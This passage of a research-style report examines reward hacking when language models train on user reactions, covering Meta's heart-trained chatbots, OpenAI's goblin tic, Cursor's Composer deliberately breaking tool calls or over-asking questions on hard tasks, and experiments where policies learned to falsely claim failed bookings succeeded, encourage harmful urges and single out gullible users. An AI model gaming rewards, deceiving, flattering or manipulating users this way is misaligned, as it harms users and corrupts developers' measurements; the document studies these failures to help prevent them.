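Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The 2024 paper on direct alignment algorithms found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also describes these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length changed the results but did not prevent over-optimisation.

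A more accurate judge is not always a better target either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes experiments with reward models that write out their reasoning before they give a score. These models beat ones that score immediately on validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers trained a policy against them. Validation tests use replies that already exist, so they don't include the new replies that a policy learns to produce in response to the judge's mistakes.

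Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helps, but they could not find a neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL the policy may spend. Moving the policy further helps until K is about as large as ln M. After that, the data contain too little information to show which of the remaining replies are better, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors.

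Because logarithms grow slowly, the formula predicts small gains from collecting more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%, and doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that concerns data, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. That part accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, even in trials where random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as its square root, so the results support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact curve.

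The formula is probably optimistic for hearts and thumbs, because it allows for noise in the labels but not bias, and user reactions have both. Aouad and colleagues also used paired comparisons from a simulated judge and left tests with human preferences to future work.

### Three gaps between the score and the user's interest

In these experiments the gold model is right by definition, so the curves show only a proxy's failure to match its labels. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can also fail to match what people intended, which their set-up cannot capture. When a company trains on user reactions, the score can differ from what is good for the user in three places.

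The predictor can misjudge the reaction, the reaction can misrepresent the user's interest, and the logging pipeline can misrecord what happened.

Logging can go wrong because software has to decide which events count as a reaction, which reply they belong to and which exchanges to leave out. Jackson and colleagues warn that the model can learn to exploit any point in this process, from data collection to the reward logic. For example, Cursor at first discarded exchanges in which its model had issued an invalid command, so the model could avoid a bad reward by issuing one on purpose.

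An A/B test can distinguish a predictor that misjudges users' reactions from reactions that misrepresent users' interests. The company deploys the trained policy and checks whether the live reaction rate has risen along with the predictor's score. If only the score has risen, the policy has exploited the predictor. If both have risen, the predictor was at least partly right about what users would do, and the company has to ask whether the extra reactions reflect better replies. The company should count live reactions outside the training pipeline, since a logging fault could inflate both numbers.

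In Meta's heart study, the version trained hardest on P[Love], the predicted probability that a user would leave a heart, received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but it also ended conversations for no reason. Because users actually left those hearts, the policy was exploiting the reaction itself rather than errors in the predictor, and a more accurate predictor would not have removed the incentive.

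Hacking may explain only some of the extra hearts. In Han and colleagues' data, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and such replies were about twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so the extra goodbyes would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, such as a more positive tone, which some users may have had good reason to like.

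Han and colleagues report that live hearts moved in the direction P[Love] had predicted, but the policy could still have exploited the predictor. If P[Love] had forecast a 50% increase and the live increase had been 28%, the direction would match even though the policy was exploiting the predictor as well as the reaction. To detect this, a developer would have to convert P[Love] scores into expected rates of heart reactions and compare the predicted increase with the live one.

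### Version 12 of Meta's character model

In Meta's chats with AI characters, one model version scored well on the reward model without a matching rise in user engagement. Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculate a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the old version's. Successful versions typically had win rates of 50% to 65% on user traffic. Version 12 reached 70.7%, but in the A/B test engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth rose by only 0.05%.

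Version 12 had given a warning by scoring worse than its predecessor on traffic from internal testing, where its win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable and had overfitted it to the user traffic the reward model was based on. They capped the win rate of later versions, and engagement began to rise again.

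Version 12 was trained against a preference model, not a predictor of reactions such as hearts or thumbs. It is therefore evidence that a learned reward can stop tracking what users do, but not that a policy can fool a reaction predictor. The policy may not have fooled the preference model either, because annotators might have agreed that version 12's replies were more engaging, while users got tired of them. The poor result on internal traffic makes it more likely that the policy did fool the preference model, and a new round of human comparisons between the two versions could have settled the question.

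Reaction predictors might not have caught the problem. In a small study, Nie and colleagues' predictors of thumbs-up and of continued conversation largely agreed with the preference model, and their scores tended to rise from version 7 to version 12. Reward models that agree with one another provide little protection if they make the same mistakes.

### Are real users hard to fool?

Jackson and colleagues are optimistic about training on real users' reactions. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score and nothing outside the benchmark exposes it, whereas real users are trying to get things done and are less forgiving. If the reward captures what users want, they write, raising it makes the model better by definition, and each attempted hack is in effect a bug report that the company can use to improve its training.

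Cursor's approach is a good answer to the worry about predictors because its rewards come from real exchanges, so a reply earns nothing merely because a second model overrates it. Gibberish that outscores GPT-5 on a reward model would fail when a programmer tried to run it. Version 12 also fits the argument, since a week with real users revealed what the win rate on user traffic had not shown.

The argument's "if" assumes that reactions reflect users' interests, so the argument cannot show that they do. Users can punish only the faults they notice before they react. Cursor's model usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough to discover that a program crashes but often too short to discover a security hole. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom may never learn that the answer was wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, some Claude users gave a thumbs-up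 after coming to believe something false, and training on their ratings would have rewarded the model for misleading them.

Demanding users don't protect against faults in the logging pipeline either. Neither of the two hacks that Jackson and colleagues describe depended on deceiving anyone. In both, the reward calculation failed to penalise something the model did, such as issuing an invalid command or avoiding an edit. The team caught the avoided edits by monitoring the model's behaviour. People will report a hack as a bug only if some measurement outside the reward shows the damage, and when users themselves reward the behaviour, the company's figures show an improvement instead.

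In Cursor's own A/B test, edits by the new model persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Both measures are close to the signals used in training, so they are weaker evidence that programmers were better off.

Even so, an edit that users keep in their software is harder to get than a heart reaction, because the code has to keep working after the user's first impression has faded. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as models take on longer tasks, since users will then judge a finished result. How much protection real users provide depends on how soon and how obviously a bad reply fails. In programming it often fails within minutes, while in companionship or personal advice the user may feel better straight away and discover the harm much later, or never.

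## Surface patterns that raise the score: farewells, cheerfulness, emoji and avoided tasks

Most reward hacks that companies have described in their own products are easy to see in a transcript. Some are habits of wording, such as needless goodbyes, and others are ways of avoiding a task the model would probably fail.

### Farewells

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight given to P[Love] in training. The weight was zero in the baseline, small in the "moderate" version and three times as large in the "aggressive" one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one.

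Users who are about to leave tend to prompt a farewell from the chatbot and may also leave a heart, which helps explain why messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. This correlation can exist even if no user likes the farewell itself. P[Love] could in principle have learned from the earlier turns of the conversation to distinguish prompted farewells from unprompted ones. But a chatbot that seldom says goodbye unprompted provides few examples of how users react when it does.

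In one example, a user greeted the chatbot. The baseline asked how it could help, while the moderate version said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye every time. Han and colleagues saw these repeated farewells mostly when a message was unclear or asked for nothing. Replies to a meaningless message hardly differ in usefulness, so a warm farewell may be enough to give a reply the highest score.

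Both versions trained on P[Love] also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question. Some of this drop may be harmless, because the count includes stock questions such as "How can I help you further?" But it hurts the user when the missing question would have revealed what they needed.

The moderate and aggressive versions differ only in degree, although Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive one. The moderate version's increase in goodbyes was 62% as large as the aggressive version's, while its increase in hearts was only about 35% as large. This fits the argument that training picks up the easiest features first, although the estimate for hearts is rough. The moderate version's gain was 9.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

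Frequent goodbyes are bad for Meta as well as for the user, because they cut short conversations Meta wants people to have. A predictor of whether the user continues the conversation would probably score farewells low, but it would also favour replies that keep people talking for no good reason.

### When a brighter tone is a hack

The most noticeable change in Meta's models was in their tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may come partly for a cheerful manner.

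A needless goodbye is clearly a fault, but a friendlier tone may be what the user wanted. The definition of reward hacking suggests that a change of style is an improvement if users would still want it after learning about all its accompanying effects, and a hack if they approve only because they don't know about those effects. Applying this test requires evidence on whether people like the tone and on what else changes when a model adopts it.

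People seem to like cheerful answers. On Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. When Arena adjusted its ranking for tone, emoji and formatting, models known for their emotional appeal, such as Grok-3, dropped, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. It is unclear from the votes how much of this preference is for tone alone, because the cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to mock them. Voters may therefore be rewarding a tone that suits the request as much as cheerfulness.

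A warmer tone can also make a model less accurate without users noticing. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with checkable answers, including medical ones. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the question included an expression of sadness.

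Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved, so the training procedure itself did not cause the loss of accuracy. Standard tests would not have revealed the loss, since four of the five warm models scored about as well as before on general knowledge, and all five did on school mathematics. Developers therefore have to test whether a friendlier model has become less reliable by using messages like those of real users, who mention their feelings and sometimes their mistaken beliefs.

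By the criterion above, the warmth in this experiment was a harmful change, because few people would accept more wrong medical answers in return for a kinder manner. The result does not show that the same happened at Meta, because these models learned warmth by imitating rewritten replies rather than from heart reactions, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warmer has the same effect. Han and colleagues' published measures for the three versions include helpfulness and safety but not factual accuracy, so it is unknown whether the new tone made the answers less accurate.

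One example shows how hard the judgement can be even when the whole reply is visible. A user told the chatbot that the day was going badly. The baseline offered to listen and ended by asking what was on the user's mind. The moderate version also offered to listen, but it replaced the closing question with a reassurance that tough times are temporary and a list of places to get support. This reply received the higher P[Love] score. It might be better for someone in serious trouble and worse for someone who just wanted to talk, and no one could tell from a heart reaction which kind of user had left it.

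### Emoji and imitation of earlier turns

Emoji became much more common in versions 11 and 12 of the model behind Meta's AI characters. At the time, Nie and colleagues were training mainly with a preference model built from annotators' choices, so a reaction predictor was not the main cause. The team considered the heavy use of emoji formulaic and inauthentic, so it changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data for versions 13 to 15. The rate fell, but in version 15 it was still more than three times that of version 1.

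The emoji spike is weak evidence that emoji put users off, because it appeared in both versions 11 and 12, which performed very differently. Version 11 was one of the most successful releases, raising engagement breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, while version 12 was the one that failed its A/B test.

Removing a feature from the reward model's input does not guarantee that the policy will stop producing more of it. Nie and colleagues deleted all emoji from replies before scoring them, but the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was imitating the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The reward model may instead have favoured cheerful wording, which tends to come with emoji.

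Imitation matters especially when a company trains repeatedly on its own product's conversations. If this month's model uses too many emoji, next month's model trains on conversations full of them. Nie and colleagues therefore clean up the prompts as well as the reward. They also traced overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" to imitation. A program that removed or thinned out such phrases in training data and prompts reduced them by 60% in live traffic.

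### How a verbal tic spreads

The best-documented example of a tic spreading comes from OpenAI, whose models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The reward responsible was for a personality, not for user reactions, but a habit that earns heart reactions could spread in the same way once it is rewarded.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The level did not seem alarming then, but a larger increase with GPT-5.4 led to an investigation. ChatGPT users could at that time select a playful, enthusiastic "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

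The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To check whether training also contributed, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. It was meant to reward playfulness, and creature metaphors were an easy way to seem playful.

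OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions of goblins became more frequent under those instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also trained later models to imitate text that its models had written, which reinforced the habit. Many of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained goblins or gremlins. The models had also developed tics of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

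OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI knew the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when that personality was not in use. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding tool Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

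The goblins are evidence that a style rewarded in one setting can appear in others. Training on hearts only in companionship chats, where a warm style is welcome, may therefore not keep that style out of other conversations. User reactions may also be slow to reveal the problem, because people react to one reply at a time, and a single goblin or cheerful farewell can be charming. The fault is in the repetition, which is easiest to see by counting a phrase across thousands of conversations.

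### Avoided tasks at Cursor

A model can also raise its average reward by avoiding tasks it would do badly. Cursor found two forms of this in Composer, its programming model, while training it on the reactions of real users. Jackson and colleagues ran a set of tests, including CursorBench, on each new version of the model before release. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench as a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.

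Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. A tool call has to follow a fixed format, and an invalid one does nothing. Cursor at first discarded exchanges with invalid calls, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call, and it did so on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Ordinary training updates could produce the pattern of broken calls without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate. When an update makes a penalised reply less likely, other replies must become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. On a hard task, most proper attempts fail and become less likely, and broken calls, which are never penalised, can gain some of the lost probability. On an easy task, proper attempts succeed and become more likely, which makes broken calls less likely. The model would therefore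 learn to break its tool calls mainly on hard tasks.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Experiments on mathematical problems support this choice. In such training, developers limit the length of an answer, and an answer that reaches the limit has no final result to check. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares several ways of handling these cut-off answers. When the team excluded them from training, finished answers became more accurate, but more and more answers reached the limit, and overall accuracy fell. The team regarded this as a form of reward hacking. When it counted cut-off answers as failures, overall accuracy rose.

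*rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports the same problem and the same solution. Many of its overlong answers were repetitive, and without a penalty, nothing in training discouraged them. Neither experiment involved users, so the weakness comes from discarding failures rather than from anything peculiar to human reactions. A developer who discards one kind of failure should expect the model to produce more of it, although discarding does avoid penalizing answers that may be sound but too long.

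The second case was harder to spot because the behaviour was sometimes right. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits to the user's code, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions Composer was already asking. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

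The arithmetic is easiest to see in an earlier Cursor product, where the company created such an incentive on purpose. Tab suggests a programmer's next change, and the programmer can accept or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

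0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. At a chance of 10%, a suggestion has an expected reward of −0.15, so showing nothing is better. This suits Tab because a bad suggestion interrupts the programmer, while showing nothing does little harm. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same number of opportunities, programmers would accept about 1% more suggestions in total and be interrupted less often.

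Unlike Tab, Composer responds to a user's request, so a needless question wastes the user's time and leaves the work undone. Asking one should therefore not be as safe for the model as staying silent is for Tab. The editing rate stabilised after Cursor changed the reward function, but Cursor has not published the new formula. Simply penalising questions could have brought back the over-eager editing that clarifying questions are meant to prevent.

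Meta's chatbot asked too few questions, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, while Cursor's Composer asked too many, because asking a question kept it from being marked down for bad code. A developer therefore cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether a reward will increase or reduce it, and has to work out how much reward the model gets for asking, answering and doing nothing.

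The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes other odd habits that Cursor's model developed in simulated training environments. The model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at times used only the terminal instead of its other tools. The team watches for such habits during training and adds rewards or penalties as they appear, including a penalty for making a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished.

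Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 covered its real-time training as a whole, so it does not show how much the two fixes contributed. The test found small improvements in persisting edits and dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. If the figure for persisting edits is the share of edits that survive, a model can raise it by making only safe edits and asking questions about the rest, a habit Cursor had to correct. The figure is more convincing when the company also reports how often the model makes an edit.

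## Flattery, deception and manipulation: when the user is what gets exploited

A needless goodbye is easy to spot in a transcript, but it is harder to tell when a reply earned its thumbs-up by flattering the user, hiding a failure or talking the user into something. A better predictor of user reactions doesn't help with such replies. Suppose a chatbot fails to book a flight. If it admits this, 2% of users give a thumbs-up, and if it claims that the booking went through, 30% do. A perfect predictor scores the admission at 0.02 and the false claim at 0.30, so training on its scores makes the false claim more likely.

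*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why users reward replies that harm them. Users react before the consequences arrive, and they cannot see everything the chatbot did, such as a failed request to a booking system. Many like to hear that they are right. A few may reward bad behaviour on purpose, to steer later versions of the model.

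Paid annotators have most of these weaknesses too. But a policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user who leaves a reaction also wrote the messages in the conversation, and may have told the chatbot a lot about themselves.

### Three ways to exploit a user

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or of their interests. For example, a chatbot may agree with a traveller's false claim that fares always fall in the last week before departure. A chatbot can also flatter the person rather than agree with a claim, which *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls "social sycophancy". If a user confesses to doing something wrong, the chatbot may reply that they did what was right for them, which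 contradicts what they said but still flatters them.

Deception is giving someone false or misleading information to influence them. For example, a chatbot might tell a traveller that their seats are reserved when the booking has failed.

Manipulation is steering someone's feelings or choices towards a particular outcome, often at the expense of their autonomy or interests. For example, when a booking for a trip to New York fails, a chatbot might not mention the failure and instead ask the traveller whether they really want to go in this weather. The weather may be awful, so the chatbot need not have said anything false. But a traveller who gives up on the trip will never find out that the booking failed.

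A sycophantic reply agrees with what the user already thinks, a deceptive one changes what the user believes, and a manipulative one changes what the user wants or does. A single reply can do all three. Deception and manipulation imply intent in everyday use, as they do in the grading instructions that Williams and colleagues wrote for their experiments. But training can produce both without any intent, as it can other reward hacks.

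### An experiment with simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested what a policy learns when it trains directly on user feedback. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 128,000 opening situations for conversations in four settings.

Language models also simulated the users. In most settings, a second copy of Llama read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Because real users rarely give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the team kept only the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, which it labeled thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth, which it labeled thumbs-down. It trained the policy on these labels, had the new policy hold fresh conversations, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

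Because thumbs are unpaired, the team used a version of Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024 and named after two psychologists who studied decisions. KTO learns from single replies labelled good or bad, without a separate reward model. Let

s = ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

be the amount by which the policy π has raised the log-probability of a reply compared with a reference model π₀, and let z be the average of s over the policy's own replies, which is the KL divergence. Training then tries to increase

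- σ(b(s − z)) for a reply with a thumbs-up
- σ(b(z − s)) for a reply with a thumbs-down

where b is a positive constant and σ is the S-shaped function from the preference model. Increasing the first quantity makes a liked reply more probable, and increasing the second makes a disliked reply less probable. Because σ flattens out at both ends, a reply that the policy has already moved far in the right direction has little further effect.

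This experiment comes close to the case of a perfect predictor. The simulated ratings are by definition the users' true reactions, so the policy could not gain from a predictor's mistakes and learned only what the users rewarded.

### What the policies learned

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: a user describes an urge, such as gambling or theft | Support for acting on the urge | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
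| Booking: the booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see this | Replies that do not mention an error | To claim success, ask for more details or cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice: a user is unsure about a risky act, such as skipping medication | Conversations in which they go ahead and enjoy it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics: a user's question reveals their political views | Agreement with those views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

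In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to hide it from colleagues.

The original model rarely wrote anything like this, but harmful replies became common within a few rounds. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and a different training method gave similar results more slowly, so the behaviour was not specific to Llama or KTO.

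Some of the settings made exploitation easier than it would be in a real product. The booking chatbot's instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. In the advice setting, people who took the risk always had a good time, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The therapy results in the table assume that every user wants encouragement, but many real people with an addiction would rather hear a difficult truth.

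### How a policy singles out the vulnerable

The team relaxed that last assumption by mixing two kinds of user in the therapy setting. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful support. For instance, a gameable user with a shopping problem wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending, while other users with the same problem wanted to be talked out of it. The policy had access to notes about each user, similar to a real chatbot's memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

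Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice, because this earns more reward than treating all users alike. Suppose users rate a reply 8 if it tells them what they want to hear and 3 if it tells them the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.9, and encouraging everyone earns 3.1. Giving good advice to 98% of users and encouragement to the other 2% earns 8, the highest possible average.

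A company that tracks average ratings would hardly notice an increase from 7.9 to 8. But training updates respond to individual conversations, and a gameable user's rating jumps from 3 to 8. Keeping only the best-rated and worst-rated conversations can strengthen the effect, because honest advice to a gameable user will often be among the worst rated.

The policy also learned to target gameable users when no notes called them gullible. In one follow-up test, the notes gave gameable users red belongings and other users blue ones, and the policy learned to encourage the users with red belongings. It learned this faster than it had from the notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another test, the opening situations were identical, so only the conversation could reveal the type of user. The policy behaved harmfully in 75% of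 conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

These follow-up tests used equal numbers of both kinds of user, which makes targeting easier. With the ratings above, encouragement earns a higher rating on average only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When half of all users are gameable, any cue that makes this more likely is enough. When 2% are, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The notes in the main experiment met this standard because the team wrote them to separate the two groups. How well a deployed chatbot could target a small minority depends on how clearly users reveal that they are gameable, and a chatbot that remembers months of conversations has far more evidence of this than one that sees a single message.

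When Williams and colleagues also asked a trained policy to write out its reasoning before it replied, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and the policy still recommended it in 19 of 20 replies. Training had never rewarded this written reasoning, so the justifications were a side effect of learning the behaviour. Because they may not show how the policy reached its answers, they are weak evidence of a plan to manipulate.

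### Why standard tests missed it

The team ran the trained policies on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test consists of quiz questions that include the user's own guess. The other consists of requests for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, with a note that the user likes or wrote them. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. Even policies trained only with gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. Policies trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from it.

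The tests include no users who depend on a chatbot therapist and want permission to gamble, so they would miss a policy that misbehaves only with such people. The harmful habits did carry over to some situations outside training. For example, a policy that had learned to nudge people towards risky acts also misled users about bookings. The low scores were therefore due more to what the tests cover than to how narrow the habits were. Adding safety data to the training, which is a way of weighting objectives, improved the scores but left much of the harm in place.

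Checking conversations like those used in training works better. A language model judge could recognise the harmful replies in the therapy and political settings, though it often missed the subtler steering in the other two. Outside testers usually cannot run this check because they do not have the company's conversations.

### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

The experiment used only simulated users, some of them instructed to reward harmful support, so the results cannot show how many real people would do the same. Williams and colleagues accept this, but they wanted to show that harmful chatbot behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions. They argue that the targeting result makes the exact number less important, since a small minority of such users is enough. Collecting real reactions would mean repeatedly deploying a chatbot that might encourage drug use, which would be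 costly and raise ethical problems.

Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment with real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince evaluators that its wrong answers to factual and programming questions are right. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than evaluators, because the policy has more information about them. This inference is reasonable for deception but less convincing for the therapy results, because failing to notice a wrong answer is different from approving of encouragement to steal.

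Real chat logs give a rough idea of how large the vulnerable minority might be. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of the Claude conversations it examined. That rate is well below 2%, but a vulnerable user will not necessarily reward harmful advice, and a user who rewards it may show no sign of vulnerability. At the same rate, a product with 100 million conversations a day would still have more than 300,000 with signs of severe vulnerability.

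Simulated users can also make training look safer than it would be with real ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared real users with language models simulating them. Among users who replied, real ones pushed back after 20.5% of the chatbot's challenges to their position and 8.2% of its endorsements. A simulator called Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. An incorrect reply raised Luna's rate of pushback by 28 to 42 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for real users. Training against Luna would therefore reward agreement less, and accuracy more, than training on real people. Other simulators came closer to the human difference between challenges and endorsements but objected far more often overall, so the direction of the error depends on which model simulates the user.

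### How people respond to flattery

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that people do rate sycophantic replies more highly. The team first measured how common such replies are across 11 leading models, and found that the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

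The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot's instructions were to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint of the study).

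Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher. In the live chat, they were also 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions. The difference in quality ratings is modest, but any consistent difference can lead training to reinforce sycophancy.

The same replies made people more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. In the live chat, participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

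The imagined disputes are stronger evidence of harm because independent readers had judged the person to be at fault. In the live chat, some participants may have been in the right, in which case the critical chatbot would have misled them. The experiments also compared support with outright disapproval, so they cannot separate a liking for flattery from a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval.

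In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. (Some of these researchers also ran the experiment on warm models.) Participants chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

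In a separate experiment, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to one of these chatbots or to none, and those given a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. After each conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling better and more understood than users of the neutral one, and found the conversation more helpful. But over the three weeks, although they spent just as much time with other people, they were less satisfied with that contact (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Still, a thumbs-up at the end of each chat would have recorded only the benefit, because the chatbot's owner does not see how users get on with other people.

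Warning users about sycophancy may not be enough to protect them from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it was sycophantic, and others saw one that also described the social harms. The warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reduce its effect on their judgement of the dispute. Cheng and colleagues also found that participants often described flattering replies as objective or fair. A company therefore can't count on its users to give flattering replies lower ratings.

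### How preference training amplifies agreement

Researchers had linked sycophancy to preference training before companies described training on heart and thumb reactions. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) worked out when such a preference makes the trained model more sycophantic.

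They consider a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. They assume that training finds the best trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the original model. In the best policy under that trade-off, the probability of each reply is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(k·r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the original model, r is the reward and k is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose that the original model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and that every agreeing reply scores half a point more than every correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5k). At k = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 41%, and at k = 4 it reaches 76%.

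When optimisation is weak, the change in the rate of agreement is approximately

k · p · (1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where p is the original rate of agreement. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a model that almost never agrees with a particular false belief will hardly change. If corrections score higher on average, the sign reverses and the same training makes the model less sycophantic. With strong optimisation the averages are no longer a safe guide, since a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest.

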